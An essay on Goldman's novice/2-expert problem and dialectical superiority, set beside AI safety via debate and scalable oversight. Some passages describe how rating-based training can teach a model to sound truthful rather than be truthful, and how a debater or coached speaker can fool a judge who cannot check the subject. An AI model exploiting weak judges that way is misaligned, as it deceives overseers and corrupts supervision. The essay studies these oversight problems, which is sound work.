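# Dialectical superiority as a novice's cue and its counterpart in AI safety via debate

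## Choosing between experts and supervising AI that knows more

People regularly have to choose between experts whose work they cannot check. A patient may hear two cardiologists recommend different treatments. At a trial, two engineers may give incompatible accounts of why a bridge collapsed, and jurors who cannot do the stress calculations must decide which of them, if either, to believe. Philosophers study such cases in social epistemology, which examines how people come to know things, or believe them with good reason, through other people. Researchers in AI safety have a similar problem. They want to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do, and one of their proposals is to have two systems argue while a person decides which won.

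Both groups need to know how much a listener can learn from an argument without following all of it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) suggested that such a listener can still learn something from the pattern of the exchange. Suppose one expert has a reply to all the evidence the other offers, and the other never has a reply in return. The listener cannot tell whether the replies are any good, but the pattern is some sign that the first expert knows more. Goldman calls this pattern dialectical superiority. The AI proposal is called debate, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set it out in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI.

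### A novice and two experts

Goldman calls his version of the difficulty the novice/2-expert problem. A novice has to decide which of two people to trust more when both claim expertise and they contradict each other. The novice either has no opinions in the experts' field or does not trust those opinions enough to settle the dispute with them. Goldman also stipulates that time, cost or ability prevents the novice from learning the subject before the decision is due. To succeed, the novice only needs to be justified in leaning towards one expert, not in accepting that expert's view outright.

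Goldman defines an expert as someone with a substantial stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. Being slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public is not enough. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and the state of opinion in a field thoroughly but can still be largely wrong about its main questions. This matters to the novice because two people can both sound like experts, and both be experts in the weak sense, while one of them is mostly mistaken. Goldman calls them "putative" experts because the novice does not know whether either meets the stronger definition.

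Experts also have to judge each other, but they can use a method that novices cannot. Goldman takes his description of it from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, who calls it calibration. A chemist deciding how far to trust a colleague can compare the colleague's statements with her own beliefs about chemistry. If she does not know someone's work, she can ask other chemists whom she has already checked this way. Either way, she relies on her own opinions about chemistry, which a novice does not have.

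This does not make the novice's position hopeless, and Goldman's comparison with eyewitnesses explains why. A juror who hears two witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime did not see it and has no view of what happened, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is. So a person can assess a source without having any opinion about what the source reports. It is less clear whether anything similar works when the source's advantage is knowledge rather than having seen the event. Goldman traces this worry to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone but a doctor could tell a doctor from a person pretending to be one.

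### Is lay trust blind?

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) defends relying on experts, but its account of the layperson's position is bleak. Hardwig believed that relativity physics is correct, but he had struggled with freshman calculus and thought he might never be able to obtain the evidence for it. He still considered his belief rational, because he had good reasons to believe that physicists had good reasons to believe it. Physicists depend on one another in a similar way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. A layperson who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder beliefs than one who deferred.

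The drawback is that the layperson cannot check what the expert says. In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig called such trust "at least partially blind" and then, as Goldman notes, dropped the qualifier. Goldman resists the word "blind" because it seems to imply that laypeople have no rational justification for trusting an expert. Usually they can find out something about the speaker. If someone in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, it matters whether the speaker is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody describes the passing traffic, you may well believe the description until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

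Hardwig's account also doesn't solve Goldman's problem of how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Hardwig grants that the layperson "will have no method for deciding" what to believe in such cases, and should suspend judgment or, if that is impossible, settle on a belief on some admittedly nonrational basis. He adds in a footnote that ranking the experts would break the tie, but that the best experts will sometimes disagree too. His only advice for a patient with two conflicting medical opinions is not to make the diagnosis personally. Philosophers such as Tyler Burge and Richard Foley think people are entitled by default to believe what others tell them, but that doesn't help a listener who can see that two speakers contradict each other.

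Philosophers disagree about whether a layperson who trusts an expert has any evidence for what the expert claims. Hardwig held that the layperson has evidence that the expert knows the subject, but that only the expert has evidence for the claim itself. On this view, when two experts disagree, the first expert's evidence counts against the second's case, but my reasons for trusting the first do not. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replied that a good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe something is itself evidence for it. Almassi's usage fits the two-expert case better, since a novice who learns that one of the engineers invented her qualifications has surely learned something relevant to why the bridge fell. But Hardwig also thinks that deferring can be rational, so whether we call the layperson's reasons "evidence" makes little practical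 difference.

### Five things a novice can go on

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might favour one expert over the other:

- the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from additional experts
- appraisals of the two by people who can judge their expertise, including the appraisals behind degrees and other credentials
- evidence of interests and biases
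- track records

Goldman thinks the last of these, the expert's track record, may be the best. Hardly anyone can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Someone who keeps getting such questions right in advance must know something that other people do not, and a novice can establish this without learning any astronomy. But novices often have no access to the record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often an expert witness has been right.

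An expert's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. Knowing about these interests doesn't help a novice much when both experts have them, and a bias shared by a whole field is even harder for an outsider to see.

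Agreement among many experts can be weak evidence for a claim. When a second expert agrees with a first, how much the second opinion should add depends on the chance that the second would agree if the claim were true, divided by the chance that the second would agree if it were false. A guru's slavish follower would agree in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The same holds for a follower who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, and for a thousand such followers. Additional experts help only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Credentials share part of this weakness because, on Goldman's account, they rest on agreement between the people who award them and the people who receive them.

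The remaining source is the experts' arguments, which the rest of this discussion covers. Arguments are an odd source for a novice to use because most of an expert's premises lie inside the field, where the novice cannot assess them, and the novice is badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman deals with this by distinguishing between being justified by the argument itself and being justified by what the arguing reveals about the expert.

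### Supervising a model that knows more

Suppose a shop owner who cannot program asks an AI model to write payroll software. The program runs and the figures look plausible, but it might still miscalculate the pay of anyone who leaves mid-month. The owner could discover this only by reading code they cannot read, or by running a test they have no particular reason to think of. They have to decide whether the program is good, with far less knowledge of it than the model has.

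Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes it as verifying the outputs of systems that know things people do not. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. The shop owner's problem is realistic. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists software engineering, complex mathematical proofs and tricky medical diagnoses as work where people can no longer simply check what a model produces.

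A juror who believes the wrong engineer gets one case wrong. A wrong verdict can do more damage in AI supervision, because developers often train models on human ratings, rewarding the answers that people rate highly. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this teaches a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. For example, a rater who keeps approving broken payroll programs because they look fine helps produce a model that is good at writing broken programs that look fine.

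In debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides who won. The judge may be a person or, as in some experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a weaker model. In the payroll case, one system would defend the program, and the other would say that it goes wrong for people who leave mid-month and point to the faulty lines. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they say that experiments are needed to tell whether this is true in a given setting.

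Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which an adviser argues for one answer, the judge can ask questions, and nobody argues the other side. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, had the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so that the judge could not succeed just by believing the adviser.

Consultancy resembles how people already use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in roughly the position of a consultancy judge. The match is only rough because ordinary models are not instructed to defend a falsehood half the time. Michael and colleagues present their version as a worst case, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a milder one without the forced false advocacy. The choice of version affects how to interpret results, since debate will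 tend to look better when compared with an adviser instructed to mislead.

### Why experimenters need to know the answer

Debate is hard to test on the questions it is meant for, because if nobody can otherwise settle a question, nobody can tell whether the judge got it right. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, so that the experimenters can score the judge. The false answer has to be plausible, or the honest debater can win because the other answer is obviously wrong. The judge must also be able to check at least something, since two debaters who have seen a coin land cannot usefully argue about the result before a judge who will never see it.

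Experimenters can make the judge less informed than the debaters by withholding material the debaters have read, or by choosing a subject the judge does not understand. Irving and Askell suggested a version of the second approach in which two human specialists debate a question in their own field before a layperson, and one of them lies. This is close to Goldman's courtroom, except that someone present knows the correct answer. When they tried it informally with a question from theoretical computer science, the layperson sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate they let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater. Two informal debates cannot show much about how good people are at judging, but the first shows that a judge can go wrong even when the lie is not especially clever.

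Testing judges on questions with known answers also limits what a good score can show. The score shows that a judge can pick the right side when somebody could have looked up the answer, but not that the skill carries over to questions nobody can look up. Irving and Askell list that further assumption among the things research would have to establish.

The resemblance between the two lines of work seems to be a coincidence. Irving and colleagues report that they came upon debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier proposal in which a person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones for an AI system to answer. Neither their paper nor Irving and Askell's cites Goldman or Hardwig.

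Even so, a debate judge faces the novice's problem in a purer form than most jurors do. Irving and colleagues point out that the two debaters can be copies of the same model. Such debaters have the same track record, the same credentials and the same interest in winning. The judge could ask other models, but if they all learned from the same sources, their agreement may be no better as evidence than agreement among a guru's followers. The judge therefore has to rely mostly on the arguments.

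Irving and colleagues use the board game Go as a comparison. An amateur who watches two professionals play a single game can guess that the winner is probably the better player, even though the amateur cannot evaluate the moves. Goldman's novice reasons about experts in a similar way. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so the amateur only has to count the score, whereas someone listening to an argument must also decide who won. If the listener cannot check the subject matter, perhaps they may conclude that the side that out-argued the other knows more, as Goldman suggests. The shop owner wants to draw a different conclusion, that the program works.

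## Direct and indirect justification from an argument

Goldman distinguishes two ways people can come to accept the conclusion of an argument. In direct argumentative justification, the listener follows the argument and can see that it is sound. In indirect argumentative justification, the listener cannot follow the argument but notices how well the speaker argues, infers that the speaker knows the subject, and accepts the conclusion because a knowledgeable person holds it.

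### What each kind requires

In direct argumentative justification, a hearer becomes justified in believing a conclusion by becoming justified in believing both that the premises are true and that they strongly support the conclusion. For example, someone who has counted 400 lorries a day crossing a bridge knows how many use it, but cannot yet conclude that it is overloaded, because they may not know how many would be too many.

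In indirect argumentative justification, the hearer infers from what Goldman calls the speaker's "argumentative performance" that she probably has more expertise than her opponent, and therefore that her conclusion is probably correct. This inference does not rely on any premise of her argument. The hearer could still make it after forgetting everything the experts had said about bridges, as long as they remembered who had answered whom.

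Goldman describes indirect justification as essentially an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains our observations better than its rivals do. Here, the hearer watches two people argue and infers that the more successful one knows more about the question. The hearer then infers from this greater expertise that the speaker's conclusion is more likely to be true.

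Direct justification can also involve an inference to the best explanation, but the inference is about the subject under dispute. If cracks appeared in a bridge a month after heavy lorries started using it, a listener may conclude that the lorries caused them, which is a hypothesis about the bridge. A listener who concludes that an engineer fell silent because he had no answer is instead forming a hypothesis about the engineer.

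Both steps of the indirect kind can go wrong. The engineer may have fallen silent because he did not hear the objection, or because he thought it too foolish to answer. And an engineer who does know more may still be mistaken about this bridge, or may be defending a client's view instead of his own. Philosophers disagree about how strong this evidence is, but a listener can use it even if he cannot assess any of the premises.

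### Esoteric and exoteric statements

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. Many of an expert's premises are esoteric. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them when the expert makes them or later.

In a footnote, Goldman divides esoteric statements into two kinds. The novice does not understand semantically esoteric statements, typically because they use technical vocabulary. Epistemically esoteric statements are ones the novice understands but cannot assess. Hardwig had earlier given an example of each from his own case, without using these terms. He could not read the books and articles that support relativity physics. He thought he could understand studies of how the mass media affect voters, but he did not know enough about research methods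 in social science to judge whether the studies were any good.

An expert can turn a semantically esoteric statement into an epistemically esoteric one by using plainer words. For example, "The lower chord has lost section at panel point six" means little to most people. "Rust has eaten away some of the steel in this beam" is easy to understand, but a listener who has never seen the beam is no better able to tell whether it is true.

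*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people without medical training read arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with everyday words in their place. Those who read the easier versions agreed with the claims more, trusted their own judgment more and felt less need to ask an expert, although the medical questions were just as complex.

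Scharrer and colleagues then tested 43 German students who firmly believed that human activity is the main cause of climate change. Each student read two easy and two difficult texts, and one text in each pair went against that belief. The results fitted the hypothesis that easy wording affects readers only when they already agree with the claim. The researchers suggest that readers become aware of how little they know when they disagree with a claim, much as they do when a text is difficult. The sample was small and all the students held the same view, but the earlier experiments found the basic effect across a range of topics. Novices' feeling that they have followed an argument is therefore poor evidence that they have direct justification for its conclusion.

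In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann gives further reasons why laypeople should not choose the expert whose arguments convince them. They often have no idea what to think about a specialised question. When they do form an opinion, what they find plausible does not correlate with what is true, and many true scientific theories seem absurd to them. Grundmann also thinks laypeople should defer to experts, and so should not use their own reasoning about the field at all.

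Grundmann presents this as a criticism of direct argumentative justification, but Goldman's definition requires the hearer to be justified in believing the premises and that they support the conclusion, not just to find the argument convincing. Grundmann's first two reasons suggest that novices will rarely meet this requirement, and Goldman agrees that they rarely do. Grundmann's rule about deferring is hard to apply when two experts disagree and the novice does not know which one deserves deference. The rule also covers only reasoning within the experts' field, so it would not stop a novice from checking an engineer's arithmetic.

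A novice who accepts all the premises may still be unable to tell how strongly they support the conclusion. Suppose two engineers agree that a crack in a bridge grew by two millimetres last year. One concludes that the bridge will fail within five years, but the other says that cracks of this kind usually stop growing. A novice would need as much engineering knowledge to assess the first engineer's inference as to assess a technical premise. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* recounts that the American judge Learned Hand raised the problem in 1901, when he asked how jurors could choose between two experts who both spoke from experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own".

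However, Goldman points out that a statement is esoteric only relative to a person's position, so it can stop being esoteric. Before a repair, only a technician may know which treatment will fix an air-conditioning system, but afterward anyone in the room can tell whether it worked. A novice who has to decide before the repair doesn't have that evidence.

### The expert's reasons and the novice's

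Goldman uses R for an expert's reasons for believing a conclusion. A novice usually lacks R because they do not know all the premises, are worse at judging what the premises support, and have not heard of most of the considerations that might defeat the argument or the replies that might rescue it. Even a complete presentation of the argument would not give the novice R. If an engineer tells a meeting that she found a crack in a weld using ultrasound, her listeners learn one of her premises, but they lack her justification for believing it, since they have not seen the scan and could not interpret it.

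The novice may still have what Goldman calls R\*, which are reasons for believing that an expert has good reasons, or that one expert has better reasons than the other. Indirect argumentative justification is one way to acquire R\*, and a track record would be another. Goldman claims only that a novice can have R\* without sharing any of R, not that novices always have such reasons or can get them easily.

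In Hardwig's account of deference, the layperson typically knows that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. That knowledge is enough when there is one expert, but when two engineers have both spent a month studying the same bridge, it gives the layperson no reason to prefer one over the other. Goldman's R\* can be comparative, so it can provide such a reason even though both engineers have done the work.

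Bad news about the speaker can also remove R\* while leaving R intact. Suppose a listener trusts an engineer because he argued well, then learns that the engineer had memorised his replies from a script without understanding them. The listener loses R\*. But if the engineer had pointed out a mistake in a sum and the listener had redone the sum, the listener would still have R, because his own calculation shows the mistake.

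### Two engineers and a town councillor

Suppose a town council must decide whether lorries may keep using an old steel bridge. One engineer, Marsh, says the bridge is safe, and another, Okafor, says it is not. One of the councillors can do arithmetic but knows no engineering.

Marsh tells the meeting that the deck weighs 180 tonnes, and that traffic adds at most 45 tonnes and snow at most 20. He says the total is 225 tonnes, comfortably below the 240 that the girders can carry. Okafor objects that Marsh has added the figures wrongly. The councillor adds them herself and gets 245. Whether or not Okafor is a good engineer, the councillor is now directly justified in believing that the total is 245 and that Marsh's argument, as he gave it, does not show that the bridge is safe.

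She is not yet directly justified in believing that the bridge is unsafe. All four figures came from Marsh, and he may have a correction, perhaps that lorries never cross when there is that much snow. But she can say that if his figures are right, the bridge can be overloaded.

Okafor then claims that last year's inspector found the bearings "severely corroded". The councillor has the inspector's report in front of her, and the inspector wrote "corroded, but not severely". She is directly justified in believing that Okafor misquoted the report, and she should stop relying on that premise, though she still does not know what state the bearings are in. Because Okafor was either careless or dishonest, she also has an indirect reason to trust his other statements less.

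Early in the meeting, Marsh says that nobody has ever measured how far the east pier moves. Half an hour later he contradicts himself, saying that measurements since 2010 show it moving less than a millimetre a year. The councillor can see without knowing any engineering that these statements can't both be true, so she is directly justified in believing that at least one is false, though she can't tell which. She has to be more careful when an apparent contradiction depends on a technical word. An engineer who calls a bridge both "deficient" and "safe" may seem to contradict himself, but "deficient" may be an inspection grade that does not mean the bridge is dangerous.

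Finally, Okafor says that Marsh has ignored fatigue in the welds, the damage that builds up in steel under repeated loads even when each load is well within the steel's strength. Marsh does not reply and turns to the cost of a diversion. The councillor understands the objection, but she cannot tell whether fatigue matters in this bridge or whether Marsh's figure for the girders already allows for it. She therefore has only indirect justification, which depends on what best explains Marsh's silence. One possible explanation is that Okafor knows something about the welds that Marsh does not. A single unanswered objection is far from enough to establish dialectical superiority, which is a pattern across a whole exchange.

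The arithmetic, the quotation and the contradiction gave the councillor direct justification only for negative conclusions, such as that a particular argument fails. This limit is likely to be common, because one bad step is enough to show that an argument fails, and that step may be exoteric. To show that the bridge is safe, she would need to be justified in every premise the conclusion depends on, including the technical ones. The failure of an argument for safety also does not show that the bridge is dangerous.

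### Trusted premises, quotations and half-checked arguments

The distinction is harder to apply when the councillor takes a premise on trust. Suppose Okafor says he measured a 30-millimetre crack in a girder, and Marsh does not dispute this. The councillor has read the town's rules, which require the council to close any bridge with a crack longer than 25 millimetres. She concludes that the rules require closure. She never saw the crack, but she seems justified in believing the premises, and she can see that they support the conclusion.

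By Goldman's definition this is direct justification, because he allows that a speaker's endorsement of an argument may help justify the hearer in believing its premises. But the hearer he imagines describes the premises and their support as "epistemically accessible to me", which sounds stricter. The definition is probably the better guide, because hardly anyone, including an engineer, has personally checked all the premises they use.

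The councillor's reason for trusting the measurement also matters. Hardwig notes that he would believe a service station attendant who told him his oil was fine, without thinking of the attendant as an expert. If she believes Okafor in the same way, because people can generally read a ruler, his skill in argument plays no part. If she believes him because he has been winning the argument with Marsh, she has indirect justification for a premise that she then uses in a direct argument for the conclusion. If Marsh says that the crack is only 20 millimetres long, the councillor must again choose which of them to believe.

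Quotations that a hearer can look up raise a similar question. Until the councillor opens the inspector's report, she has only Okafor's word for what is in it. She may have some reason to accept his word if he gives a page number while Marsh is sitting there with a copy, since he would expect Marsh to catch a false quotation. That reason is about the speaker, and she no longer needs it once she has read the page. But she then knows only what the inspector wrote, and if she believes it, she is trusting the inspector instead of Okafor. Hardwig makes this point about a patient who is told to see a cardiologist and asks doctors in the area about the local ones. He says the patient has only "extended and refined this reliance" on experts.

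Arguments that a hearer can only partly check are the most difficult. Suppose Marsh's case is a chain of eight steps, all of which must be right, and the councillor can check four of them. If those four are correct, she is justified in believing that the conclusion follows if the other four are also correct, not half justified in believing the conclusion itself. Suppose she gives each step she has not checked a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. Before she checks anything, the chance that the whole chain is sound is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. After she finds four steps correct, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The improvement comes from her own checking, but the 90% is an estimate of Marsh's reliability. If Marsh had instead offered eight separate arguments, each sufficient on its own, the councillor could rely on one that she had checked completely and ignore the rest.

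She might also treat the four correct steps as a sample of Marsh's work and become more confident that the others are correct. This is reasonable only if the sample is fair. If Marsh knows which steps a councillor can check, he may take more care over those.

Sometimes a reader can check every step on the page and still have to trust the author. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) discusses a test for whether a large number is prime. The mathematician picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. A prime number passes every time, while a number that is not prime passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices, so its chance of passing ten random trials is at most 1/4¹⁰, less than one in a million. But a reader who repeats all ten calculations cannot tell whether the mathematician picked the numbers at random or searched for ten that would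 pass.

Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. He argues that mathematicians do not accept the random test as a proof because they want published proofs to be transferable. Expert readers can check the test's calculations directly, but they also need to know how the author produced them, and in this one respect they are in the same position as the councillor.

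### Most hearings mix the two

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between asking "what is true" and asking "whom to believe", as *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* puts it. Listeners normally ask both. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) draws on Hugo Mercier's review of the evidence on how people evaluate what others tell them. People consider whether a message fits what they already believe and whether the reasoning for it is good. They also consider whether its source had access to the relevant information, has been right before and has an incentive to be careful, and whether other people agree with the source.

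Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo add that novices differ in how good they are at each task, so two councillors may reasonably rely on different things. A former accountant might go through Marsh's figures, while another councillor might pay more attention to who answers questions and who avoids them. The two philosophers match Goldman's use of experts' arguments with the ways people assess content. That match fits direct justification, but in indirect justification the novice uses the arguments to assess their source.

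A single belief can also rest on both kinds of justification. The councillor may end the meeting thinking that the bridge should close to lorries because Marsh's own figures add up to more than the girders can carry. She did the addition herself, but she accepts the 240-tonne limit because Okafor, who had every reason to attack Marsh's figures, did not challenge it, and she thinks an engineer of his ability would have noticed if it were wrong. Another councillor might reach the same conclusion without doing any addition, by remembering that Okafor had said the sum was wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a similar difference among AI judges, where some check a critic's objection and others merely repeat it.

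A councillor who uses both kinds of justification has to avoid counting the same thing twice. Once she has worked out that the total is 245, she learns nothing more about it from Marsh's carelessness. But his carelessness is still a reason to wonder whether he got the weight of the deck right.

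## Dialectical superiority as a sign of expertise

The councillor could learn very little from Marsh's silence about the welds, because people leave a single objection unanswered for many reasons. Suppose the rest of the meeting goes the same way. Marsh cites a load test, and Okafor explains why that test could not have detected fatigue. Marsh cites the grade of the steel, and Okafor answers that too. When Okafor gives his own evidence about the welds, the bearings and the east pier, Marsh never has a reply. The councillor still can't tell whether any of Okafor's objections is sound, but she has seen that only Okafor answered the other's arguments.

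Goldman calls this one-sided pattern dialectical superiority. A rebuttal, or defeater, would cancel or weaken the evidence if it were correct. Goldman requires only an "ostensible rebuttal" each time. He says the expert who keeps offering them seems to be doing better in "formal" terms, and he takes this as an inconclusive sign that she has more information about the field, a better method of using it, or both.

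The novice needs some understanding to recognise an attempted rebuttal. If Okafor says that the load test used empty lorries, he is attacking the test. If he says that a haulage firm paid for the test, he is giving the councillor a reason to suspect bias, which is a different kind of evidence. She can tell these apart without knowing any engineering. But if Marsh responds to a point about fatigue with two minutes on "residual stress", she may not know whether he has answered it or changed the subject.

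Goldman says that by dialectical superiority he does not mean "merely greater debating skill". A witty speaker who wins over the audience by making an opponent look foolish, but rebuts none of the opponent's evidence, is not dialectically superior in his sense, whereas an engineer who mumbles but answers every objection is. However, a clever debater can also invent answers that sound like rebuttals, so debating skill may still have produced the pattern of apparent rebuttals.

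Goldman adds two weaker signs, quickness and smoothness. An expert who replies at once may have already worked out answers to the other side's points, while one who hesitates may be hearing them for the first time. Goldman calls these signs "far more tenuous" because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A careful engineer may also hesitate because she wants to think before she speaks.

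### From the pattern to the conclusion

From this pattern the councillor can infer that Okafor probably knows more, and from that, as in any indirect justification, that he is more likely to be right about the bridge. Some made-up numbers show how much the evidence weakens on the way. Suppose the councillor starts with no idea which engineer knows more, so she gives each a probability of 0.5. She thinks that if Okafor knows more, the chance of seeing this pattern is 0.6. If Marsh knows more, Okafor might still come out ahead like this, perhaps because Marsh is shy or badly prepared, and she puts that chance at 0.2. After the meeting, the probability that Okafor knows more is

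(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

Now suppose that on questions like this the better-informed engineer is right 70% of the time. The bridge is either safe or unsafe, so exactly one of them is right. Okafor can be right because he knows more and the better-informed engineer is right this time, or because Marsh knows more and has made a mistake. The probability that Okafor is right is therefore

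(0.75 × 0.7) + (0.25 × 0.3) = 0.525 + 0.075 = 0.60.

So a lopsided meeting has raised the councillor's confidence that Okafor is right from 0.50 to 0.60. Even if she became certain that Okafor knew more, her confidence could not exceed 0.70, because the better-informed engineer is right only 70% of the time. If the question were so hard that the better-informed engineer was right only 55% of the time, the same meeting would raise her confidence to just 0.525.

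Whether 0.60 is enough depends on the decision. A council would probably close a bridge to lorries if it thought the bridge had a 60% chance of being unsafe. A patient might not agree to an irreversible operation if the surgeon recommending it had a 60% chance of being right.

Only the ratio of the two chances, 0.6 and 0.2, matters. If they were 0.06 and 0.02, the councillor would still end up at 0.75, because the pattern would still be three times as likely if Okafor knew more. Dialectical superiority could therefore be rare and still be informative when it occurs.

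A similar calculation explains why Goldman describes a whole exchange and not one good reply. If a single unanswered objection is only 1.2 times as likely when Okafor knows more as when Marsh does, it is very weak evidence. Six such objections, if independent, are about three times as likely (1.2⁶). But they often won't be independent. If Marsh left all six unanswered because he had slept badly, the councillor has learned little more from the six than from one.

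The calculation also assumes that the exchange is evidence about the bridge only because it is evidence about which engineer knows more. If false claims are generally easier to rebut than true ones, Okafor's series of answers would favour his conclusion even if the two engineers were equally well informed. Goldman's argument doesn't rely on false claims being easier to rebut.

### When a speaker can buy the performance

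In a 1998 paper that Goldman summarises in a footnote, the legal scholar Scott Brewer discusses dialectical superiority under the heading of "demeanor". He warns that demeanor is an especially poor guide to expertise where people will pay a lot for a convincing one. Such a market flourished in ancient Greece, where the sophists taught rhetoric for money, and it still thrives in adversarial legal systems.

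In the councillor's example, enough coaching would make Okafor's performance useless as evidence, even if the meeting went exactly as before. Suppose he had been coached so well that he had a 0.6 probability of outperforming Marsh in this way whether or not he knew more. The probability that he knows more is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30), or 0.5, which is where the councillor started. The probability that he is right also returns to 0.5.

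Usually she will only suspect coaching. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that Okafor was coached, whichever engineer knows more. If Marsh knows more, the chance of the pattern is then 0.4, halfway between 0.2 and 0.6. The probability that Okafor knows more falls from 0.75 to 0.6, and the probability that he is right falls from 0.60 to 0.54. Suspicion alone therefore removes more than half of the confidence she had gained.

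One reply is that Brewer's worry applies mainly to quickness and smoothness, which Goldman himself distrusts. A coach can teach a witness to sit up straight and answer without hesitating, but somebody on Okafor's side would have to know a good deal about steel bridges to prepare a sound answer to each piece of Marsh's evidence.

This reply helps less than it seems to, because the rebuttals only have to look sound to the councillor, and inventing an objection that impresses a layperson takes much less knowledge than finding a correct one. The person who wrote the answers may also know that the bridge is safe. Coaching is therefore a problem for rebuttals as well as for demeanour, though rebuttals are probably harder to coach.

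A better reply is that the councillor can sometimes find out about coaching. She can ask Okafor who helped him prepare, or ask both engineers a question that neither could have expected. Even without knowing any engineering, she can notice if one of them, fluent until then, struggles to answer. This helps her judge whether her estimate of 0.2 was reasonable, though not who is right about the bridge.

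### Does using the cue already take expertise?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) objects more generally that novices cannot use any of Goldman's five sources of evidence in the way Goldman hoped. People on both sides of a dispute use these sources, Levy argues, so they give us no grounds for saying that one novice is trusting well and another badly. Levy doesn't deny that the sources are appropriate signs of reliability.

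Levy thinks dialectical superiority can expose someone who barely knows a subject or can't argue. But it helps little in disputes like the one over climate change, where both sides can put forward sophisticated speakers with a smooth answer to everything. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts "every single time", unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

The pattern may mislead, as it does when a coached speaker faces an honest expert who isn't used to arguing in public. It may also never appear. If Marsh's client also pays for a coach, both engineers will have an answer to everything. The councillor will then have to judge whose answers are better, which is a question about engineering.

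Levy compares a novice who tries to answer a specialist question to an expert who commits "epistemic trespassing", which means settling a question in another field by personally assessing the evidence. For example, a virologist trespasses by deciding whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its economic costs. Philosophers who write about trespassing generally think we should distrust such judgments. Levy argues that if we can't rely on experts outside their own fields, we have even less reason to rely on people with no expertise at all.

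Goldman's novice could respond that she is counting replies rather than judging the engineering, so that she can avoid questions she can't answer. But if she only counts, a prepared speaker can fool her, and if she tries to allow for that by deciding which replies are good, she needs the knowledge she lacks.

I think — to put the matter in the councillor's terms — she has a way out in some cases.

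Even without engineering knowledge, she may know or be able to find out whether either engineer was coached, whether both had the same time to prepare, and what each stands to lose by saying something false. These facts affect how likely the pattern would be if Okafor knew less than Marsh, and so how strongly it suggests that Okafor knows more.

Levy's claim about debaters is also a claim about frequency, but Levy offers no measurements. If prepared debaters beat genuine experts almost every time, a novice who knew she was watching such a contest should take winning as a sign of *not* being the expert. If the councillor's probabilities are reversed, so that the pattern has probability 0.2 if Okafor knows more and 0.6 if Marsh does, Okafor has only a 0.25 chance of knowing more. But a novice often won't know what sort of contest she is watching.

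The objection is most convincing for public disputes that have gone on for years. Levy remarks that if track records could settle such a dispute, people would usually have used them to do so already. The same is probably true of dialectical superiority, because a side that couldn't answer the other would have lost its audience or found better speakers. A dispute between two engineers at a single council meeting hasn't gone through that process, so the cue may still work there.

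Levy himself thinks people use such signs to extend their existing trust to new people and claims. How well a councillor extends her trust will therefore tend to depend on whether she already trusts the right institutions. This view seems right about many political disputes, where listeners already support a side and are quick to hear its replies as decisive. It fits the bridge case less well, since the councillor had never heard of either engineer.

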